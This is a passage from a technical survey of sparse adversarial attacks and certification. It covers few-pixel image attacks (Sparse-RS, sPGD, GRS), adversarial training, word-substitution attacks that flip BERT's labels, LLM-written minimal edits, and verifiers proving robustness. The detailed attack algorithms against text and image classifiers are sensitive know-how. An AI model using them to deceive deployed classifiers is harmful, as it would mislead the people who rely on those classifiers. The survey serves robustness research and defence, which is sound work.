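The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but the standard method takes a difference. The search compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the one that brings the model closer to an error. It runs for up to 100 generations and needs only the model's output probabilities.

The main tests used a noisier version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle. The table shows how often one pixel was enough to cause any wrong label:

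| Network | Kaggle images, evolution | Kaggle images, random changes | Original CIFAR-10, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The figures for the original dataset are the better guide, because Su and colleagues attacked only images in it that the network had classified correctly. On ImageNet, changing one pixel flipped the decision of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 16% of 150 images.

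When the attack succeeds on a correctly classified image, it finds an exact minimum, because at least one pixel must change. But the search was inefficient, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 model evaluations per image on the Kaggle data. CornerSearch can try every pixel of such an image at all eight extreme colours in 8,192 evaluations.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS keeps a single candidate and improves it by trial and error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, designed it as a black-box attack, meaning that it sees only the model's outputs. (A white-box attack can also read the model's parameters and gradients.) It starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours, with each channel at 0 or 1. It then repeats these steps:

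1. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
2. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Run the model on the result. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search proceeds, similar to reducing the step size in gradient descent. In the untargeted ImageNet tests, it started by swapping 15% of the chosen pixels at a time and ended at 1.5%, with a minimum of one pixel. With a budget of 200 pixels, it swapped 30 at a time at first and 3 in the last fifth of the run.

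Sparse-RS raised the error of two ordinary ImageNet networks to 98.2% and 95.8% by changing 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels, with at most 10,000 queries. PGD₀, a white-box attack that takes gradient steps and then keeps the changes to only k pixels, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Sparse-RS flipped every decision when it could change 150 pixels, and the median number of queries was 25 on one network and 49 on the other.

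A result about linear models helps explain how so few queries can be enough. Suppose a linear model has d Boolean features and the attack swaps one feature at a time. Croce and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries needed to find k features from among the best m is less than:

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With 150,528 features, random swapping takes fewer than 9,000 queries on average to find 50 of the best 5,000. Finding the best 50 takes about 12 million, according to the paper's exact formula. Random swapping is therefore much better at finding one of many adequate sets than at finding a particular set. If only a few sets of k pixels flip a decision, Sparse-RS will probably miss them.

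Sparse-RS also lowered an earlier estimate of how many pixels must change to fool the MNIST model built by Schott and colleagues. The Pointwise attack had needed a median of 22 pixels against that model and 36 against its black-and-white version. With only 12 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the models' error on 100 images to 55% and 51%, respectively, so the median number of pixels needed for those images is at most 12 for both models.

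### sPGD: separate scores for location

Sparse-RS does not use gradients even when they are available. sPGD, the white-box attack from Zhong and Liu, uses them to choose both the pixels and their new values. sPGD writes a perturbation as a mask multiplied by an amount of change for each pixel. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so sPGD gives every pixel a continuous score and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.

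Each step moves the scores along the gradient of the loss, as if the mask were the scores, and moves the amounts of change by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The mask changes only when an unselected pixel's score overtakes a selected pixel's. If k is 2 and the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, many small steps may pass before the third pixel replaces the second. If the mask stays the same for three steps without a flip, sPGD draws new random scores.

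sPGD can use either of two gradients to update how much each pixel changes. The projected gradient refines the current choice by updating only the k pixels in the mask. The unprojected gradient also updates pixels outside the mask, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a useful value. Neither works better on every model. sPGD can also choose whole rows, columns or patches if it scores those instead of individual pixels.

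Sparse-AutoAttack runs unprojected sPGD, projected sPGD and Sparse-RS in that order, for up to 10,000 steps each, and passes only the unbroken images to the next attack. The combination helps because the attacks fail on different models. With 20 pixels, projected sPGD left 17.9% of images unbroken on a network trained against l1 attacks, while Sparse-RS left 25.0%. On a network trained against sPGD itself, projected sPGD left 75.9% unbroken and Sparse-RS left 36.2%.

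### Proposals and acceptance

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains these differences by splitting each attack into a proposal rule, which generates the next set of pixels and colours, and an acceptance rule, which determines whether the attack adopts it. Sparse-RS generates proposals at random and accepts only improvements, whereas sPGD uses the gradient to generate them and accepts every step, even those that make a flip less likely.

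In a simple model, the acceptance rule greatly affects how many steps an attack needs. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack may change 20 pixels, and the decision flips once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every change succeeds in at most about one step in 70 million. An attack that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds.

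The gradient's prediction guarantees a gain only when the predicted gain is larger than the prediction's maximum error. For a change v, that error is at most λ‖v‖²/2, where λ limits how fast the gradient can vary. The ½ appears because the gradient has shifted by at most λt‖v‖ after a fraction t of the change, and t averages ½ along the way. A colour pixel has three channels that each move by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most 3 and the error is at most 1.5λ. If λ is 0.1, a predicted gain of 0.2 guarantees a real gain of at least 0.05, but a predicted gain of 0.1 does not guarantee any gain.

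The paper doesn't estimate λ for real networks. It measures how well the gradient predicts true effects during a search, with the mixed results described in the section on greedy attacks, and derives five rules:

- Accept a swap only if the true loss falls, whatever the gradient predicts.
- Follow the gradient's ranking loosely when choosing pixels to add. The chance of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its predicted gain in standard deviations above the average and T is 4. A pixel with z = 2 is then 1.6 times as likely as an average one. With T = 1 it would be 7.4 times as likely.
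- Follow the ranking more closely when choosing pixels to drop, with T = 1. On four robust ImageNet models, dropping pixels this way gave up 35% to 37% less progress than dropping them at random.
- Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's sign. This was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.
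- Don't propose the same pixel again until a swap succeeds. The gradient stays the same until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to a few top-ranked pixels.

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) follows these rules. Like Sparse-RS, it starts from k random pixels and swaps fewer pixels as it goes on. Each step runs the model once and computes one gradient.

### GRS against the ensemble

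The main comparison covered 18 settings. Thirteen used CIFAR-10 networks, with 5 or 10 pixels for an ordinary network and 20 for eleven networks trained for robustness. The other five used ImageNet networks with 50 pixels. Every attack ran for 10,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the settings, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Network | k | Better sPGD run | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | Ensemble and GRS together |
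|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every pixel | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small Euclidean changes | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
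| ImageNet, XCiT trained for robustness | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of the 18 settings and roughly level on 9, where it was at most one point weaker. It was significantly weaker on the remaining setting, the network in the third row that was trained against small Euclidean changes. In further ImageNet tests with 20 and 100 pixels, it was at most 1.2 points weaker than the ensemble.

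GRS also uses less computation than the ensemble. If a gradient takes as much computation as two runs of the model, 10,000 steps of GRS are equivalent to 30,000 runs per image, while the ensemble can take up to 70,000. On three CIFAR-10 networks, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, and the three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds in total. Those totals come from running every member on every image. In normal use, the ensemble skips images it has already broken, so the difference in time is probably smaller.

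The rule of accepting only improvements mattered by far the most. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. Replacing its colour rule with random extreme colours made an earlier version 0.9 to 2.5 points worse on five CIFAR-10 settings. Proposing pixels uniformly at random made that version 0.5 to 1.3 points worse.

On the two networks trained against sPGD, the gradient's rankings were worse than chance and its colour choices were no better than chance. GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one of them, and it is unclear why. The measurements covered only single changes, so they may have missed a benefit that builds up over many swaps.

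GRS can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker has no access to gradients.

### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues reported that adversarial training alone didn't protect networks against sparse attacks, and they added a defence called truncation. Each unit in the first layer normally multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the products. Truncation discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding the rest. Suppose k is 1 and the products are 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3. If an attacker changes an input so that the 1 becomes 100, the ordinary sum rises from 4 to 103, but the truncated sum rises only from 2 to 6.

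Later work made adversarial training effective by using a stronger attack. Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of sPGD on each batch of training images. They let the attack change up to 120 pixels per image, to prepare the network for attacks that change up to 20. Their sAT method trains the network on the altered images, and their sTRADES method also trains it to give similar outputs for the original and altered images.

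Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, then tried to make this training faster. With one step of sPGD per batch, sAT failed completely. One network trained this way classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack used in training, but 0.0% under the ensemble. Scaling down the one-step changes didn't reveal the weakness, as accuracy never fell below 69%. The one-step attack perturbed the wrong pixels, and the network had learned to resist changes only at those pixels.

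Their solution, Fast-LS-l0, uses the sTRADES loss, adds random noise to the training images and replaces each label with a soft label that spreads some probability over other classes. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Against small changes to every pixel (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
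| Against small Euclidean changes (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against small l1 changes (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against PGD₀ (2 networks) | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 took 50 minutes to train, while the 20-step method that scored 65.5% took over five hours. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, one-step training took about 44 hours instead of 325 or more.

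The PGD₀ rows show how misleading a weak test can be. One network scored 56.0% against PGD₀, the attack it had trained on, but only 2.4% against the ensemble. The best current figures, 65.5% and 63.0%, may also be somewhat too high. Zhong and colleagues measured them with the ensemble, and GRS later lowered the ensemble's figure for sTRADES by about three points.

### Why a failed attack doesn't rule out k changes

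When an attack fails with k pixels, the minimum could still be k or less. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. In each of these 718 cases, one search failed although k pixels were enough. GRS and its earlier version broke the same number of images, but each broke 256 that the other missed.

A 32 by 32 image has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, and a run of 10,000 steps tries at most 10,000 of them. Sparse-RS and GRS also give every new pixel an extreme colour, so they can miss a flip that requires an intermediate colour. A longer run or a new random start often finds more flips, but only a proof that covers the whole l0 ball can rule out a flip.

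A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. In the five-feature example from the first section, the score starts at −10, changing a, d or e adds 4 each, and changing b and c together adds 11. Suppose a search with a budget of two has chosen a and d, for a score of −2, and swaps one feature at a time. Replacing either with b or c lowers the score to −6, and replacing either with e leaves it at −2, so the search rejects every swap. It never reaches b and c, which would flip the decision. With a budget of three, it can succeed by changing a, d and e. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that the minimum is three, when it is two.

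## Word substitution in text: choosing positions and replacements

A pixel can take any value in its range, but a word can only turn into another word. Most text attacks therefore start by giving each word a finite list of allowed replacements. If the text is w₁ … wₙ and Bᵢ is the list for word i, the minimum-change problem becomes:

minimise the number of replaced words subject to f(w′) ≠ f(w), where each w′ᵢ is either wᵢ or a word from Bᵢ

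For a sentence of 20 words with five replacements each, the number of ways to replace exactly k words is C(20, k) × 5ᵏ:

| Words replaced | New sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 142,500 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 |
| 5 | 48,450,000 |

A 20-word text with five possible replacements per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which is too many to run through a classifier. But if changing a few words is enough to flip the decision, a search can find the minimum without trying every version. Checking every change of up to three words takes 147,350 runs, which is practical for a small model. For a 100-word review with 14 replacements per word, the same check takes about 445 million runs.

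### How the list determines the minimum

The allowed replacements for each word are supposed to preserve the text's meaning, so that a new label is a mistake. A word with an empty list of replacements can't be changed. Adding words to a list can lower the minimum number of replacements needed to flip the label but can't raise it, because every flip that was possible with the shorter list is still possible. However, if the list for "terrible" includes "great", one replacement may flip the label of a film review, and the new label is probably correct.

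Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, compared three sources of replacement words. In one example sentence, the dictionary WordNet had no synonyms for "pie". Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together, gave "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". The third source was HowNet, a database that labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and each has a sense labelled with the same sememes. This rule gave about 60 replacements for "pie", including "cheese" and "popcorn". On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, sememes gave an average of 11 replacements per word, while the other two sources each gave about 3.

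Allowing more replacement words makes flips easier to find, but it also makes substitutions more likely to change a sentence's true label. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the embedding lists, the share of SST-2 predicted labels flipped by an attack on the transformer BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. The share of altered sentences whose true label stayed the same, according to human readers, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. A one-word minimum found with the loose list is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than one found with the strict list.

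### Particle swarm search

Zang and colleagues described the task as combinatorial optimisation and separated the making of the lists from the search through them. Their search keeps a "swarm" of 60 candidate sentences and runs for up to 20 rounds:

1. Create each candidate by replacing one random word of the original.
2. Score each candidate by the probability that the model gives to the target label. Stop if any candidate gets that label.
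3. Record the best version of each candidate so far, and the best version in the whole swarm.
4. Let each candidate copy some words from its own best version and some from the swarm's best. Early rounds favour the first and later rounds the second.
5. Replace one more random word in each candidate with probability 1 − 2r, where r is the share of words already changed, then return to step 2. Once half the words have changed, this step does nothing.

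The score doesn't penalise replaced words. The search limits the number of changes only by starting with one replacement and adding new ones less often as the total grows. It also stops at the first flip without trying to restore any of the original words, so the number of replacements it finds is an upper bound on the minimum needed.

Both the sememe lists and the swarm helped. These are the success rates against BERT on SST-2:

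| Replacement list | Greedy search | Swarm search |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| Sememes | 74.8% | 91.2% |

With sememes and the swarm together, the attack flipped 98.7% of BERT's labels on IMDB film reviews while changing an average of 3.69% of the words. On SST-2 it changed 8.24% of the words, or one or two in a typical sentence. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded 78.9% of the time and changed 11.72% of the words. These were strong results for 2019, but human readers found that only 72.0% of the altered SST-2 sentences kept their true label, compared with 90.0% of unaltered ones.

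### Diminishing returns

Greedy search has no useful guarantee for classifiers in general, but it has one if each replacement helps less when others are already in place. This property is called submodularity. Let f(S) be the score for the new label after changing the words in S. Then f is submodular if

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T)

whenever T contains S and e is outside T. Suppose replacing "loved" raises the score by 5, replacing "great" raises it by 4, and replacing both raises it by 7. Replacing "great" is worth 4 by itself but only 2 after "loved", so returns diminish. The pair b and c from the first section does the opposite, since changing c gains nothing alone and 11 after b.

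Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied the fixed-budget version of the problem. They define f(S) as the best score that any replacements at the positions in S can achieve. This f never falls as S grows, because a word can always keep its original form. They show that the problem is NP-hard in general, then prove submodularity for two simple kinds of text classifier:

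- The first is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no allowed replacement may lower any filter's response.
- The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, with a memory consisting of a single number. The weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be concave and never decrease.

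The first result holds because a maximum has diminishing returns. If a filter's highest response is 3 and two replacements would raise it to 5 and 6, the first replacement adds 2 on its own but nothing once the second has been made.

However, the first theorem also appears to require that each word have only one replacement. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose three filters all start at 0 and the score is their sum. Word 1 has two possible replacements, with filter responses of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Word 2 has one replacement, with responses of (2, 0, 0), and word 3 has one, with responses of (0, 2, 0).

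| Words that may change | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

Allowing word 2 to change adds 1 when word 1 is the only other word that can change, but 2 when words 1 and 3 can both change. The gain increases because the best replacement for word 1 depends on which other words can change. This can't happen if each word has only one possible replacement, so the proof holds in that case.

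### The best score and the fewest changes

When the score f is submodular and never falls as replacements are added, greedy search with k replacements achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest rise in f that any k replacements could achieve. At each step, adding all k of the best replacements would close the gap between the current score and the best one, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

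This guarantee is of little use for finding the minimum number of changes. If five replacements are just enough to flip a label, five greedy replacements might get only 63% of the way there and leave the label unchanged. Finding the fewest changes that reach a target score is a separate problem called submodular cover. *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (Chen and Crawford, 2023) contrasts it with the fixed-budget problem.

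The same argument about gaps gives a weaker guarantee for cover. If k replacements can reach the target, i greedy steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ⁱ of the gap. Getting within a share ε of the target therefore takes about k ln(1/ε) steps. With k = 5, getting within 1% could take 21 replacements, more than the number of words in a 20-word sentence.

If scores are whole numbers, a gap smaller than 1 must be 0, so greedy search reaches the target exactly. Laurence Wolsey proved in 1982 that greedy search then needs at most on the order of k log f_max steps, where f_max is the highest score. *Few Cuts Meet Many Point Sets* (2018) restates this result. Set cover is a special case of this problem, so no fast algorithm can do much better in general. A classifier's score is rarely a whole number, so closing the last part of the gap can take many more steps.

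Running a fixed-budget algorithm with larger and larger budgets doesn't avoid this difficulty. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013) shows that this approach finds a set at most 1 + ε times as large as the minimum, but the set is guaranteed to reach only 63% of the target. Chen and Crawford note that greedy search has no useful guarantee if adding a replacement can lower the score. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee even half the target score with a polynomial number of score evaluations.

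### Local search

Greedy search can't undo a poor early choice. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, allow three moves at each step:

- replace one more word
- restore a replaced word
- exchange one replacement for another

The algorithm scores every possible move and makes the best one if it raises the score. It stops when the label flips or when no move would raise the score.

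The tests covered 5 language tasks, 8 datasets, 26 models and 75,909 inputs. Local search had a higher success rate than the original search method in 25 of 26 cases. Against BERT on SST-2, it matched the swarm's success rate (89.6% against 89.4%) with 344 model queries per sentence instead of 1,642. Simple greedy methods needed fewer queries but flipped fewer labels. On another set of film reviews, one greedy method flipped 78.6% of BERT's labels with 128 queries, while local search flipped 92.9% with 614.

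Local search also tended to change slightly fewer words. For one negative IMDB review, it flipped the label by changing three words, replacing "poor" with "short", "bad" with "tough" and "pointless" with "superfluous". The earlier greedy method replaced five words in the same review. With embedding lists, local search replaced four words and a genetic algorithm replaced eight. With sememe lists, local search again replaced four and the swarm method replaced six, so the older methods all changed more words than necessary on this review.

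Flips of one or two words are exact minima for that list of replacements, although the paper doesn't point this out. The first step tries every single replacement, so a two-word flip means that no single replacement was enough. On SST-2 the average change was about 8% of the words, again one or two per sentence, so many of the results must be exact minima. For three or more words, the search gives only an upper bound because it never tries every pair. It also restores a word only if that raises the score, not to make the change smaller.

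Liu and colleagues present their theorem as the first performance guarantee for the problem in general cases. They conclude that if the score is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, local search achieves at least a third of the best possible score, or half if some word has more than two replacements. If the score is not submodular, the guarantee is reduced by a penalty that depends on how far the score departs from submodularity.

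There seems to be a gap in this guarantee. The proof gives a score of 0 to every set that contains two replacements for the same word, since such sets are forbidden. Suppose a word has replacements a, x and y, and {a} scores 0.4. Adding x to {a} lowers the score by 0.4, but adding x to {a, y} changes nothing, because that set is already forbidden. Diminishing returns would require the first change to be at least as large as the second, and −0.4 is less than 0. So the two conditions for the factor of one half can't both hold unless the scores are trivial. For the same reason, the penalty in the general theorem is normally so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

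The argument does give a factor of one half if forbidden sets instead receive scores that keep f submodular and nondecreasing. But that factor wouldn't guarantee a flip, because half of a best probability of 0.98 is 0.49, which isn't enough to change a two-class decision.

### Do transformers have diminishing returns?

A transformer doesn't meet the conditions of Lei and colleagues' theorems. Its attention layers combine information from every position in the text, so the effect of replacing one word can depend on all the others. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked didn't meet the conditions either, because it had 512 memory units and their theorem for recurrent networks requires one.

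Direct tests are also evidence against exact submodularity. Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts for each of three models and found only one text with a submodular score, for a recurrent network, and none for BERT. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example in which adding replacements lowered the score for BERT, and the gain from one further replacement rose from 0.0024 to 0.0281. However, *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), which compares search algorithms for text attacks, suggests that the problem may be approximately submodular for transformers.

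These findings are compatible, because the exact test fails on even the smallest violation. Liu and colleagues also measured the score as a probability, which affects the result. Suppose two replacements each move the margin by exactly 1 towards the new label, which starts at a probability of 1%. The first replacement raises it to 2.7% and the second to 6.9%. The second gain is larger, so the probability fails the test, even though the effects on the margin add up and sorting would find the exact minimum. A test based on the margin would be fairer, since the choice of scale doesn't change which replacements flip the decision.

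One of Liu and colleagues' examples violates submodularity on both the probability and logarithmic scales. One replacement raised BERT's probability for "negative" from 2.43 to 2.72 hundred-thousandths on its own, and from 2.66 to 3.14 after "cinema" had replaced another word. Measured in log probability, which closely follows the margin when probabilities are this low, the gain rose from 0.11 to 0.16. The words therefore interact, though not very strongly in this case. Approximate submodularity is plausible for many texts and would help explain why simple searches often work, but it doesn't prove that any particular result is close to the minimum.

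### Minimal edits written by language models

More recent studies often drop the lists and prompt a language model to rewrite the text with as few changes as possible. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, in which one model edits the text and a separate classifier, BERT in the main tests, is used to check whether the label flips. If it doesn't, the first model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. The process stops as soon as the label flips.

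The table compares iFlip, run with written critiques, against a single direct request. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits in both cases. Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1.

| Text | Single request: flips, similarity | iFlip: flips, similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.4%, 0.87 | 99.6%, 0.90 |
| News articles | 41.6%, 0.71 | 90.0%, 0.53 |
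| SNLI, first sentence | 40.2%, 0.90 | 56.6%, 0.82 |
| SNLI, second sentence | 53.4%, 0.93 | 68.0%, 0.86 |

On news articles, iFlip more than doubled the flip rate, but its outputs were much further from the original text. Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure of how many words changed, because a complete paraphrase may score higher than a single swap that reverses the meaning.

iFlip stops at the first flip, so it never tries to shrink a successful edit. When Wang and colleagues let it continue, some later versions no longer flipped the classifier's decision. Applying the Pointwise attack's clean-up step to the changed words would be safer.

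Kalyvas and colleagues instead asked models to edit text to flip their own predictions. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews with the basic prompt, it rose from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model to 82.4% for the largest, and from 16.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 94.0% for the largest. Measured by edit distance, the largest Llama model changed about 12% of the text and the largest Qwen model about 22%. On SNLI, both changed around 22%.

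Such an edit can be far from the minimum. In one example from their prompts, the original sentence is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The basic prompt produced "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which required seven word edits, counting deletions. When the model first had to name the decisive words, it changed only three: "dull" to "engaging", "predictable" to "enjoyable" and "failed" to "managed". Both versions flipped the label. Across all the tests, naming the words first usually kept edits closer to the original, but it didn't consistently make them more likely to flip the label.

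Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, could check for true minima because they used small tables instead of free text. Each of their three datasets had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, such as every combination of age and education in a given range. They asked seven language models to classify all of them, so they knew the nearest flip for every input. They measured distance by how far the values moved, so the nearest flip may not be the one that changes the fewest features.

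When asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models found the nearest flip 2.9% of the time. OpenAI's o3 often chose extreme values. When asked what would make it predict a house price above $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models found the nearest flip 14.9% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. But many of these edits were too small to work, and on the income data the share that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

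The models in Mayne and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and Kalyvas and colleagues also used older ones, so current models may do better. An edit from a better model would still give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that flips the decision. With a fixed list of replacements, an exhaustive check can rule out smaller edits when the minimum is small. Free rewriting has no such list, so to prove that an edit is minimal, one must first decide which other edits to allow.

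## Proving that no few-pixel change exists

For a short text with fixed lists of replacements, a program can try every change of two or three words. Images can't be checked this way, because a 28 by 28 digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel can take any value in its range. A verifier is a program that rules out huge numbers of changes with a single calculation. If it proves that changing k or fewer pixels can't flip the decision, the minimum is at least k + 1.

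If a verifier proves that changing four or fewer pixels cannot flip the decision, and an attack flips it by changing seven, the minimum is five, six or seven. If another attack succeeds with five, the minimum is exactly five.

The two bounds do meet on small networks. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, tested a new verifier on eleven of them, with 100 images each. Leaving out misclassified images and those with a known attack of three pixels or fewer, 940 pairs of an image and a network remained. FocusBranch proved for all 940 that three pixels were not enough. Four-pixel attacks were known for 91 of these pairs, so their minimum is exactly four. Five-pixel attacks were known for another 109, and FocusBranch failed to rule out four pixels in only 10 of the 849 pairs it tried, so at least 99 pairs have a minimum of exactly five. (The paper doesn't count exact minima, but these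 figures follow from its totals.)

### Bounding a network's output

Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes a range that contains each unit's value. This is simple in the first layer, because each unit's total is a linear function of the pixels. The ReLU function makes it harder because it bends at zero. If a unit's total can be negative or positive, the verifier replaces the function with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it.

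The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. If the lowest value of that function is above zero, no permitted change flips the decision. If it is zero or below, the result is inconclusive, because the straight lines are approximations and the true margin may still be positive.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give a small example. A network has three inputs between −1 and 1, of which any two may change. Its output is

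8 + 2 relu(n₁) − relu(n₂)

and the task is to prove that this never falls below 0. The first ReLU term can't be negative, so only a large n₂ could cause trouble. Its formula is −4y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃, and its current value is 3.15.

| Input | Weight in n₂ | Current value | Best new value | Largest rise in n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −4 | −0.3 | −1 | 2.8 |
| y₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y₃ | 3 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.05 |

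Only two of the three inputs may change, so n₂ can reach at most 3.15 + 2.8 + 2 = 7.95. The output is then at least 8 − 7.95 = 0.05, which completes the proof. If all three inputs could change, n₂ could reach 9, and the output would only be certain to stay above 8 − 9 = −1, which is too low to prove anything.

### The k largest contributions

The bound adds the two largest contributions because, for any linear function, the worst case over an l0 ball of radius k is the sum of the k largest pixel contributions. This is also why sorting the contributions finds the fewest pixel changes that flip a linear classifier.

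This calculation loses no precision, even though the l0 ball isn't convex. A linear function has the same lowest value over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull of an l0 ball is the overlap of the box of valid inputs and a stretched l1 ball. To find whether a point is in the stretched ball, we divide each input's change by the distance to its limit in that direction and check that the resulting fractions total at most k.

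Dropping the box loosens the bound, even though the stretched l1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull when there are hundreds of pixels. Without the box, the whole budget can go on one input, so the worst case becomes k times the largest single contribution. In the example, n₂ could then reach 3.15 + 2 × 2.8 = 8.75, and the proof would fail. In tests with five or six pixels, the bound without the box did worse than one that let every pixel in the chosen set change at once.

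Even the exact worst case is rarely enough for a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried to prove that changing any single pixel could not flip a decision. On a fully connected MNIST network, where every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before, the bound proved this for 94 of the 97 images where it was true. On the largest convolutional MNIST network, it succeeded for none of 94. It also failed on every image from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. One reason is that each unit's range assumes the worst pixels for that unit, and the final bound combines these ranges even though no single change could produce them all. This problem is smaller when the change is confined to fewer pixels, so verifiers divide the image into smaller sets of pixels.

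### Covering designs

A covering design is a list of pixel sets, called blocks, such that any k pixels lie together in at least one block. If no change within a single block can flip the decision, no k-pixel change can. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven blocks cover all of them:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Pixels 2 and 7, for instance, are both in the block {2, 5, 7}. If a verifier proves all seven blocks safe, it has also proved every pair safe.

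Larger blocks save far more work. A block of 200 pixels contains about 2.5 billion sets of five. Dividing the total number of sets by the number in each block shows how few blocks could possibly be enough for a 784-pixel image when five pixels may change:

| Pixels per block | Fewest blocks possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 10 | 9.7 billion |
| 50 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 32,400 |
| 200 | 962 |

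Real designs need more blocks than this because their blocks overlap. Using larger blocks reduces the number needed, but each one is harder to prove safe.

### From Calzone to the convex hull

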